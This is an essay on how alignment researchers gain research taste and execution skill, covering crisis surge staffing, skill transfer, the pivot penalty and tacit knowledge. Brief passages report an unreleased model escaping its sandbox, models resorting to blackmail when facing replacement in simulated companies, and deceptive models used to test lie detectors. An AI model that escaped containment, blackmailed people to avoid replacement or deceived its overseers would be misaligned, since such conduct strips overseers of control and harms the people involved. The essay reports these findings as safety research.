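# Research taste and execution skill in the training of alignment researchers

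## The claim and its terms

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Researchers work in the safety teams of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in small specialist organisations, in universities, or alone on a grant. Many first proved themselves in another field, often as engineers in industry or academia, so those who hire and train them have had to judge how long a newcomer takes to become useful.

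A common view is that a good engineer or scientist from a nearby field can run alignment experiments within weeks or months, but that learning to judge which problems and experiments matter takes years.

### From a question to a published result

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper by Anthropic's interpretability team, shows where research taste and execution skill are each needed. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which are nearly unreadable because nobody chose what each number stands for. In 2023 the team made some progress on a toy model with a single layer. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large stock. Many of the features matched something a person could name, such as text in Arabic script. It was still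 unclear whether this would work on a model that people actually use.

Deciding that the question deserved months of a team's time took research taste. The method might have failed at scale or produced millions of meaningless features, and the team could have spent those months on another problem. They would learn only late in the project whether they had chosen well.

The team then made smaller decisions. They chose to study Claude 3 Sonnet, record a layer about halfway through it, and allow up to 34 million features. Next, they had to record the model's internal numbers over an enormous amount of text, train the autoencoders on them, and find out which passages set off which feature. This work was execution, and it was hard. In a comment on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 report by yams, Jones and colleagues, a member of the team later said that the team's paper would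 have been impossible without research engineers tackling serious engineering problems.

The team needed taste again once it had results to interpret. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote, the team artificially amplified it, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This test took little work compared with training the autoencoders, but someone had to see that it was the one to run. The team also found features connected with deception and with security holes in software, and had to judge how significant they were. The team warned readers that a model can represent deception without being about to deceive anyone. Writing the paper also took execution skill to analyse and plot the data correctly, and taste to judge which results readers should take away.

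### Execution skill and research taste

Execution skill is the ability to carry out a chosen piece of research by writing the code, running the experiment, analysing the data and reporting the findings. Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended decisions, such as which problem to take up, which experiment to run and which result to trust.

Definitions of research taste vary in breadth. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who mentors newcomers, uses the term for every ambiguous decision in a project. These decisions include choosing a problem, telling an odd result worth pursuing from noise, foreseeing that an experiment will be inconclusive, and finding the one claim in a mess of findings that deserves a paper. Others use the term more narrowly. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines it as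 "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry", which is mostly a matter of choosing problems. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its write-up uses "taste" to mean picking promising directions, scoping projects and setting priorities without constant guidance.

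The claim that "taste takes years" is at least plausible if taste means choosing problems. But if taste means every open-ended decision, part of the claim looks wrong, because a researcher who designs a small experiment in the morning may know by evening whether the design was good.

Taste is therefore worth splitting by its feedback loop, the time and steps between making a decision and learning whether it was good. Strategic taste concerns problems and directions, where feedback takes months or years. Tactical taste concerns designing and reading single experiments, where feedback takes hours or days. In Anthropic's project, trying the method on a full-sized model was a strategic decision, and turning up the bridge feature was a tactical one. Nanda makes the same split and expects tactical taste to improve much faster. Nanda also counts debugging code as tactical taste, though most people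 would call it execution, so the boundary between taste and execution is not sharp.

MATS instead sorts researchers into three types, which Yams and colleagues proposed for it after 31 anonymous interviews with senior figures in the field. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas, usually by joining theory to experiment. Amplifiers manage people and projects and support other people's research. These types do not correspond neatly to the two skills. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and Iterators can develop strong taste by running a great many experiments. Yams and colleagues list Nanda as an Iterator. The types converge with experience, so much that it is often impossible to classify a senior researcher.

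### Why the claim matters in a crisis

All this matters for ordinary hiring, but it matters much more if alignment work has to happen in a hurry. *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021), an essay on LessWrong, starts from the idea that most alignment work may be done in a final period of a few months to a few years, and asks what to prepare beforehand. One reader replied that some people have no good reason to work on alignment now but would make it their main concern once somebody declared the crunch, and that a network should be ready to call on them. Another expected help from people in related fields, much as BioNTech turned from cancer to a COVID vaccine. Such people are surge staff, outsiders to alignment whom an organisation brings in on short notice during a period of acute AI risk.

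The scenario has since become less hypothetical. *It's Crunch Time* (2026), from the podcast newsletter The Cognitive Revolution, said crunch time was "arguably here now" and urged readers who were still waiting to get involved. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

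Most of the planning so far concerns how to recruit people. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concluded that the United States government's existing legal routes for bringing in outside experts would be too slow and too limited in scale for an AI-related national security crisis. Stock options create conflicts of interest for people from industry, and hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate specialists quickly. LawAI's proposals include a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts who already have security clearances. *Case for emergency response teams* proposes a reserve of researchers and managers, and draws on a volunteer research effort during the COVID pandemic. That effort most often lacked project managers, particularly ones who could also do research. If an AI crisis went the same way, a surge might run short of Amplifiers before ideas.

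What surge staff could do after arriving depends on the claim about skills. Suppose a crisis lasts six months. An engineer who needs six weeks to become productive can still contribute more than four months of work. But if strategic taste takes three years to develop, no newcomer will develop it before the crisis ends. Newcomers would have to rely on a senior researcher who already has it to decide what they should work on and how to read the results.

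### Three propositions

Anyone who reasons this way is asserting three things at once, and each could be wrong while the others hold.

The first is that execution skill and taste are distinct, so a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Employers tend to talk as if this is true. Some of those in the later MATS interviews wanted mentors to fill in a structured evaluation of each fellow, with separate entries for research taste and execution speed. But a few of the people yams and colleagues interviewed thought that a measure of general intelligence, or a score on the CodeSignal programming test, would be enough to spot a promising Connector. The report calls this belief rare. If it is right, an organisation in a crisis could find people with the potential for good judgment by giving everyone a coding test in the first week.

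The claim also holds that execution skill transfers quickly while taste grows slowly. Nanda asserts outright that taste grows slowly, and adds that taste from other fields often translates poorly. Yams and colleagues assert both parts. They write that someone with proven technical ability, given a problem and a community, becomes an arguably useful researcher "relatively quickly". Hiring Connectors from outside the field is nearly impossible by comparison, they write, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. The details in their report are less encouraging about how quickly execution skill transfers. Iterators from the general talent pool can need six months or more of further training, at least as long as the crisis in the example above. Many software developers would "risk drowning" in the code of a large AI company. They also write that,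 in most cases, the skills to contribute meaningfully to the field take years to develop. That is hard to reconcile with "relatively quickly", unless contributing meaningfully takes much more skill than being arguably useful.

The two skills could also be distinct but grow at about the same pace. A surge of new researchers would then gain execution skill and research taste together, whether early or late.

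The last proposition is that someone else can supply the taste. The demand for Iterators already depends on this. According to yams and colleagues, safety teams at the large AI companies have a long backlog of experiments they would like to run. In a comment under the report, one of its authors recalled interviewees asking for about fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. That ratio makes sense only if the judgment of very few people can direct the work of dozens. But the backlog also includes questions that nobody has yet turned into experiments, and a newcomer who takes one on needs some tactical taste from the first day, even if someone else picked the question.

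How much taste a surge would have to borrow depends on how scarce taste already is, and people disagree about that. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that execution is no longer the main bottleneck because AI is rapidly automating it. In this view, the field is held back by a shortage of strategic judgment and by the difficulty of turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question that someone can study. Africa does not expect AI to take over that judgment within 18 months. Yams and colleagues had checked an older version of the same idea, that AI safety lacks research leaders above all, and found it only partly accurate. Small organisations mostly form around a founder's vision and have quite a few ideas to work with. The author who recalled the request for fifty Iterators went further and compared the field to physics just after relativity,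 when, in a line credited to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. One reader objected to the method, saying that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

A more radical doubt is whether the available taste is any good. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay subtitled "A Postmortem", claims that the large majority of AI safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, when they should be looking for plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. It calls this "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. If most senior researchers choose problems this way, surge staff could succeed in borrowing their taste and still spend the crisis on the wrong problems. The essay mostly takes its diagnosis as given and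 concedes that many people will reject it.

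## What carries over when a researcher changes field

The claim that surge staff could run alignment experiments within weeks or months assumes that most of the execution skill from their previous jobs would carry over. Psychologists call this transfer and have disagreed for more than a century about how much of it happens.

### Shared elements

One long-standing explanation is that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have parts in common. In a 1901 experiment, psychologists had people guess the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. Once people had made one or two thousand guesses, the psychologists tested them on other shapes. With one exception, people improved less on the new shapes than on shapes like those they had practised, and some did not improve on the tests at all. The exception was a person who had noticed a tendency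 to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, a habit that works as well for triangles as for rectangles.

Skill could be uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was twice as large for areas of 41 square centimetres as for areas of 42, and the psychologists calculated that chance could not explain all such jumps.

They had only measured how well people did the new task immediately. They pointed out that practice might leave someone no better at a new task at first but quicker to learn it. Faster learning may matter more for surge staff, since nobody expects a physicist to train language models well immediately.

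Later research did not settle how far transfer reaches. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) quoted one psychologist who saw almost total agreement among reviewers that little transfer occurs, and another who cited numerous studies in which people learned critical thinking that carried over to new settings. Barnett and Ceci attributed the disagreement to a failure to define "far". Two tasks can differ in subject, physical setting, time passed, purpose, whether people work alone or together, and whether they write, talk or use their hands. Three more differences concern the skill itself, including how much a person has to remember unprompted. Because tasks can differ in these nine ways, Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to look for a single figure for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but other important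 conditions had never been tested.

It is hard to say whether an experimental physicist or a software engineer faces the bigger change on joining an alignment team. The physicist's subject changes a great deal, but the purpose of the work hardly does, since both jobs consist of finding things out by experiment. The engineer may keep the same tools but has to get used to work whose product is a finding.

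People can also fail to transfer a skill they have. *Transfer*, a review for teachers of biology and the life sciences, divides the process into three steps: recognising that something you already know is relevant, recalling it accurately, and applying it. A newcomer who fails at the first step looks incompetent but might need only a hint. If a senior researcher tells a physicist to treat a noisy test of a model like an uncalibrated instrument, the physicist may need no further help. Seeing that resemblance is close to tactical taste, and in this case the senior researcher can point it out in a sentence.

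### Three newcomers and one experiment

It is easier to judge how much carries over for a particular experiment. Researchers on a four-month fellowship at Anthropic studied what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls, and rigorous filtering of the numbers did not prevent this. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model.

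The table gives a rough idea of how much of their earlier work would help a machine-learning engineer, a software engineer or an experimental physicist do this experiment. The entries are inferences from what these jobs usually involve, and nobody has measured them.

| What the experiment needs | Machine-learning engineer | Software engineer | Experimental physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to generate and filter the numbers | Most carries over | Most carries over | Much carries over, often from smaller programs |
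| Training the student model | Nearly all carries over | Little, apart from managing the computers | Little, apart from patience with long runs |
| Statistics to tell a preference for owls from noise | Some carries over | Little carries over | Most carries over |
| Controls to rule out other explanations | Some, from removing parts of a system to see what changes | Some, from tracking down bugs | Most carries over |
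| Knowledge of what others have tried | Much about training, less about alignment | Very little | Very little |

The software engineer might have the numbers ready by the end of the first day and then claim more than they support. Any model asked to name a favourite animal will sometimes name the owl. To show that the student model has picked up a preference, the experimenter has to ask many times, train more than one student, and measure how much the answers vary anyway.

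The physicist would probably worry about this without prompting, and would also want a second student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference for owls. Training on numbers might change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference, and the second student would reveal this. But the physicist might need weeks to learn how to train either student.

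The comparison between different base models is harder to think of, though running it takes little more than another round of training. A researcher has to suspect that the preference is transmitted through something the two models share from the start, and someone who has never worked with such models has little reason to suspect that. Experience with controls in general therefore carries over, but knowing which control this experiment needs depends partly on knowing the subject.

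All three would have trouble with the last row. Reading lists help, but authors rarely write up what failed, so a newcomer can spend a month on an idea that people in the field gave up on years ago.

These differences may partly explain why yams and colleagues gave such a mixed picture of how quickly technically able newcomers become useful. A software engineer has several gaps to fill before running a first experiment, including some in execution, whereas a machine-learning engineer has few.

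### A laboratory that recruits outsiders

Anthropic's recruitment suggests that many people can fill those gaps in a few months. In its call for fellows, Anthropic says that applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about credentials. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined Anthropic full time to work on safety.

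Some of this work went well beyond repeating known experiments. One fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of the safeguards on some of its deployed models. Other fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. They found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement.

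This is decent evidence that newcomers can do useful alignment research within four months, though a published paper can still be poor. It is weaker evidence about outsiders in general, because Anthropic chose these people from its applicants and the figures come from a page meant to attract more of them. The page does not break the results down by background, so the physicists may have published less often than the machine-learning engineers, or taught themselves machine learning for a year before applying.

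The fellows also did not have to find their problems alone. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it closely with a mentor. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. The publication rate therefore reflects the fellows' execution skill and a good deal of research taste supplied by the researchers and mentors. A surge would use roughly the same arrangement, so the fellowship is a useful precedent, but it cannot show how the same people would have done without mentors.

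### Know-how that papers leave out

Close mentoring may be necessary even for execution skills, because some of what an experimenter knows is never published. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of gas laser.

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser early in 1970. The equipment was fairly small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people with a working laser,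 or by exchanging staff. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period.

Some of the trouble came from secrecy. Laboratories were competing, and they often answered a visitor's questions without volunteering anything more. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done the work but never enables anyone else to do it.

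But the builders did not fully understand why their lasers worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory tried to follow this advice and could not make them. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In another case, success depended on an electrical property of a transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. One group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

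Collins calls this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it but have not put it into words and perhaps cannot. He came across it again in a study of sapphire crystals. Russian physicists had measured the crystals' quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibration dies away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that researchers in the West did not successfully repeat the measurements until 1999, some 20 years later, and that a lack of tacit knowledge caused at least part of the delay. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compared science to "learning a language or culture".

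Collins thought the laser was especially well suited to his argument, and did not claim that it was typical. The field was new, so few people had learned the relevant skills as students, and its physical apparatus made tacit knowledge unusually easy to see. Alignment experiments should be easier to copy, because a team can publish its code and data, and another team can run them unchanged. Anthropic's fellows did something like this when they released a tool for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer, which other researchers can use on their own questions without visiting the fellows.

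A newcomer who can run somebody's code still has to learn, before adapting it, which settings can change freely and which will ruin the result without an obvious error. The people who wrote the code may be as mistaken about this as the laser builders were about their electrodes. Knowing which details matter is partly execution skill and partly tactical taste, and the laser builders had learned both at once by getting a laser to work.

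Tacit knowledge does not have to take years to pass on, which is encouraging for a surge. With access to the right people, laboratories could build a working laser, sometimes after several visits and failed attempts. But access was scarce. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries piled up. One of the laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and told Collins that demands for lectures and appearances had halted his development programme for a year. In every successful transfer, the source had already built a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one, and failed. A crisis organisation could run into the same problem if it had managers pass on technical advice from its busiest researchers.

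### The pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), by Hill, Yin and colleagues, provides by far the largest body of evidence on changing field. Nature published it the following year as *The pivot penalty in research*. They examined about 26 million papers and 1.8 million patents, and found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less often the new work has a large impact.

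To measure how far someone has moved, they compare the journals that a new paper cites with those the same author cited over the previous three years. Each set of citations becomes a list of numbers, one for each journal. If N is the list for the new paper and P the list for the past, the size of the "pivot" is

1 − (N · P) / (|N| × |P|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals one when journals appear in the same proportions in both lists, and zero when the lists have no journal in common. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites A 15 times and a new journal, C, 20 times. The pivot is 1 − 450 / (25 × 50), or 0.64, which is close to the median of 0.60 for 2020 papers that had nothing to do with COVID-19. For patents, the calculation uses technology categories instead of journals.

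Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the figures were 8.0% and 3.8%. The pattern held in 93% of scientific fields, and in most of them it has grown stronger over the past five decades.

Weaker researchers may change topic more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. The papers closest to a researcher's previous work were 2.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to be hits, and the most distant ones were 1.8 points less likely. Most of the raw gap remains in this comparison.

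Papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% by citations than among the top 5%. The data therefore do not support a general rule that outsiders are worth the risk because an occasional brilliant idea makes up for frequent failures. Some outsiders do succeed, as some of Anthropic's fellows did, but an organisation that recruits people because they come from distant fields is favouring a group that does worse on average.

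### Moving under pressure

Researchers usually choose when to change topic, and may do so when their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that push people into new areas, such as the retraction of a paper they had cited. They followed almost 147,000 researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Relative to the comparison group, the first group's pivots grew by 2.5 percentage points after the retraction and their rate of hits fell by 0.4 points. Both changes were larger among researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once. This strengthens the case that moving itself does harm, although researchers whose earlier work rested on a bad result may also lose standing or momentum for other reasons.

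The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer match for an AI surge. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers concerned the disease, which nobody had studied before that year. Their authors had moved unusually far, with a median pivot of 0.82. Because the papers were too new to have many citations, Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had been hits. COVID papers appeared in more influential journals on average, but authors who had come from further away did worse than those whose earlier work was close to the subject. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared in less influential journals, on average, than non-COVID papers whose authors had moved a median distance or less.

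The penalty was slightly milder for researchers early in their careers, but it was still strong. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors produced papers with more impact, and COVID teams had 1.5 more members than usual for their fields. But the penalty persisted within those teams, both with and without grant funding. When Hill and colleagues accounted for all these factors together, it shrank only slightly.

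This result is only weak evidence against the idea that a newcomer can borrow taste from a co-author, because the analysis counts anyone the researcher has not published with before as a new co-author. That person may be a leading virologist or another newcomer, and may have joined to run the statistics. The analysis does not isolate teams in which an expert in the new field chooses the question and interprets the results. Anthropic's fellowship comes closer to that arrangement, but has no comparison group.

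### Taste, knowledge or citations

A paper can miss the top 5% because its author chose a dull problem, did not know the field well enough, or was unknown to the people who might have cited it. Which of these is the cause matters for surge planning, because a team can teach a newcomer what it knows far faster than the newcomer can develop strategic taste. A lack of citations would hardly matter in a crisis if the work were sound.

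Reputation seems to account for part of the penalty. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, which have much the same readers, the penalty was about 28% less steep. The rest is harder to attribute to reputation, because the penalty also appears among investors and inventors, who have little stake in academic reputations. Stock-market reactions implied that patents with the largest pivots were worth 29% less than those with the smallest, and later patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots.

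Researchers who change field may also lack relevant knowledge. Papers with large pivots tended to combine sources that researchers rarely cite together, but they lacked a base of familiar combinations. Earlier research had found that high-impact papers usually have such a base, plus a small amount of novelty. A newcomer's paper may contain an interesting idea that connects poorly with what people in the field already know. Hill and colleagues interpret this as a shortage of relevant expertise, which corresponds to the last row of the table above.

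Poor taste could still be the cause, because we can't tell from citations whether an author chose a bad question or handled a good one without knowing the earlier work. But the comparisons within one person's career rule out the idea that people who change field simply have worse judgment everywhere. If taste is to blame, it must have worked in the old field and stopped working in the new one. Neel Nanda's remark that taste from other fields often translates poorly would fit this pattern, but so would a lack of knowledge about the new field.

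Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarised an evaluation of the working paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The single evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the finding, but thought Hill and colleagues had paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journal editors want might explain some of the result, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

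Hill and colleagues answer the last objection fairly well in the supplement to the Nature paper, where they repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. They also varied the period over which they counted citations, which partly answers the worry about timing. Changing journal preferences are a harder problem for the COVID result, because there the journal is the measure of success.

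The study by Hill and colleagues is at best a rough guide for many likely surge staff. Its measure treats a preprint series, where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, much like a journal. A machine-learning researcher who turns to alignment will often keep citing the same conferences and preprints, and so might register as having barely moved, however much there was to learn. The physicist would register a very large pivot. The software engineer would probably not appear at all, because the study includes only people with at least five papers or patents.

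Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that Nature's editors responded by saying science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields. Rewards might persuade more people to move, but they would not supply the knowledge that newcomers lack. Hill and colleagues conclude instead that organisations should hire people who already know the new area and support a wide range of researchers before anyone knows which will be needed. For AI, that would favour training a reserve of researchers in advance over recruiting one after a crisis has begun.

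The study does not settle how long the penalty lasts. It compares each paper with its author's work from the previous three years, so someone who stays in the new field gradually stops counting as a newcomer. Hill and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether a researcher whose first attempt fails should persist or go back, and a six-month surge would consist almost entirely of first attempts.

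## How research taste is learned and why it is slow

How much a newcomer's judgment could improve after a first attempt depends on how people acquire research taste.

Neel Nanda has written a detailed account of this for interpretability research, based on his own work and on supervising more than 20 papers. It reflects one practitioner's experience and is not based on measurements.

### Taste as trained intuition

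Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network. The network's guesses are bad at first, but training compares each one with the right answer and adjusts the network slightly, and after enough varied examples the guesses become good. A new researcher's hunches also start out bad and improve as the researcher sees the results of many decisions. Nanda thinks that talent matters, but that people learn most of their taste and should expect to start with very little.

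Explicit knowledge supports a researcher's hunches. An interpretability researcher has to know how a language model processes text and what each standard technique can reveal. They can then work out why a hunch might be right, or overrule it. It also helps to know which problems in the field matter, what others have tried, and which advance would make others possible. Nanda thinks people can pick up much of this knowledge by reading and talking to experts. Hunches take longer to develop because researchers have to see how their decisions turn out, and some kinds of decisions produce very few outcomes to learn from.

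*How I Think About My Research Process*, the first post in a series by Nanda, divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the findings. All four stages call for taste. Some decisions, such as whether to abandon a direction, fall between the tactical and the strategic, and a researcher may need weeks to learn whether they were right. Nanda expects people to get better at rejecting bad ideas sooner than at having good ones. This suggests that surge staff could usefully criticize plans before they can propose good ones.

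Researchers can quickly learn to read a plot, but Nanda counts noticing that a result only seems to support a claim among the slow skills. Some tactical taste therefore takes much longer to develop than the hours or days a single experiment lasts.

Nanda's timetable for learning interpretability starts with at most a month on the basics, or about 200 working hours. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Next, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint unless it is going very well. On this schedule, the learner begins working up to full projects within about two months. Nanda sets no deadline for developing taste. He tells beginners to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor.

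The timetable covers only the execution skills needed for independent research. Nanda warns that most industry labs expect considerably better engineering, because hundreds of researchers share one large codebase, and he thinks those skills take much longer to gain. He also describes interpretability as unusually easy to learn alone, with short feedback loops and modest computing needs, so other branches of alignment may well take longer.

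Experience in another field can bring counterproductive habits as well as benefits. Nanda warns that taste often translates poorly between fields, and he expects even established scientists to relearn some of their instincts, though perhaps faster than a beginner would. Spending months reading papers before writing any code is one habit he sees in academics. That may be sensible where each experiment costs a year's budget, but in interpretability it delays the feedback that is easiest to get, which comes from running experiments.

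### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied the same problem in firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and were surprised to agree on most points.

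Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats skilled intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and those memories supply the answer. Fire commanders, for example, usually considered only one course of action. They pictured how it would play out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because they had seen or imagined a great many fires over more than a decade.

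Such intuition develops only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Both conditions hold fairly well for a nurse judging whether a baby is ill. More experience or education doesn't help much when there are no regular cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study of political forecasting in which experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

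Saying that taste takes years assumes that choosing research problems is like chess, where players do improve, though becoming strong may take a decade. If it is more like long-range political forecasting, senior researchers have little strategic taste for others to rely on. Which comparison fits better probably depends on the decision. Kahneman and Klein cite earlier research that lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, and intelligence analysts and people who select staff among those that perform poorly. But they believe that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

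People find it hard to tell which of their own intuitions deserve trust. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate. Similarly, Nanda has noticed that researchers generally become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions are any good.

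Success at short-term tasks can make this worse. Kahneman observes that financial professionals and psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on some short-term judgments and then feel confident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Similarly, a researcher whose experiments have worked for ten years could easily come to trust their own choice of research direction. Surge staff who rely on that researcher's taste would benefit from asking whether the track record covers choosing directions or only running experiments.

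### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments "kind" when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, before other symptoms appeared. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

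Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) define the difference more exactly in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. People learn in one setting and use what they have learned in another. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Suppose a manager hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so he cannot learn from experience whether the test works, and hiring more people the same way may not help.

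Research has similar gaps. Most failed projects never become papers, so someone who learns from papers sees mainly the successes. A researcher whose first theoretical project goes badly may avoid theory from then on and never find out that the failure was bad luck. A famous researcher's favourite direction may attract the best staff and the most computing power, and succeed partly for that reason.

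The definition also gives a reason why taste from other fields transfers poorly. A physicist working in a kind environment may have learned real regularities about which physics projects succeed. Applying that judgment to alignment creates the mismatch, even though the original learning was sound.

### The outcome nobody can safely observe

Alignment adds another difficulty, because researchers often cannot see the outcome they care about most. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely deploy a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately given a flaw. They then have to judge what the results imply for the system they are worried about.

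Suppose a team builds a lie detector and tests it on models trained to lie about known facts. The team can find out in a day whether the detector beats a simpler method, which is good feedback for tactical taste. Learning whether it would catch a more capable model that had started lying for reasons of its own is much harder. If the team counts the project as a success and moves on to a bigger detector, its strategic taste has received feedback only from a substitute, the models trained to lie.

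Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear standards of success. On fuzzy tasks, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to check, but on others human judgment is systematically flawed. In their view, this last group includes steering a body of research and deciding how far a test result bears on alignment. They are mainly concerned about AI agents taking over such work, but they also expect undetected errors when humans do it.

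Other sciences have recovered from bad collective judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. In alignment, the event that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

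This argument is strongest for future systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models' written reasoning frequently reveals their intentions or their behaviour is obviously deceptive. Some alignment work can also be tested fairly directly, for example by checking whether a defence against jailbreaks stops the people attacking it. Researchers can develop sound judgment by working on such problems, but it may not hold for more capable models. In Hogarth's terms, this again depends on how well the setting where they learn matches the one where they apply their judgment.

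Even when no danger is involved, judging a research direction can take years, and the verdict may still be unclear. Anthropic published its large-scale work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. By September 2025, Nanda, who had worked on the method, was writing that it had not transformed the field as he had hoped. He thought the early enthusiasm had made some sense at the time, and he still recommended the method for exploring unfamiliar behaviour in models. Someone trying to learn from this case whether scaling up the method had been a good choice would not get a clear answer.

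### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose, generously, that every decision eventually got a clear yes or no. How many outcomes would it take to distinguish a researcher with no judgment, who makes the right choice half the time, from one with modest judgment, who is right 60% of the time?

The answer depends on how much error is acceptable. A common standard allows a 5% chance of mistaking luck for skill and requires an 80% chance of detecting skill that is really there. These choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 on the normal curve, and the number of outcomes is

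n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

A researcher who runs three experiments a week collects 153 outcomes in about a year, while one who chooses two projects a year needs more than 75 years. By the same formula, better judgment shows up sooner because it leads to a higher success rate.

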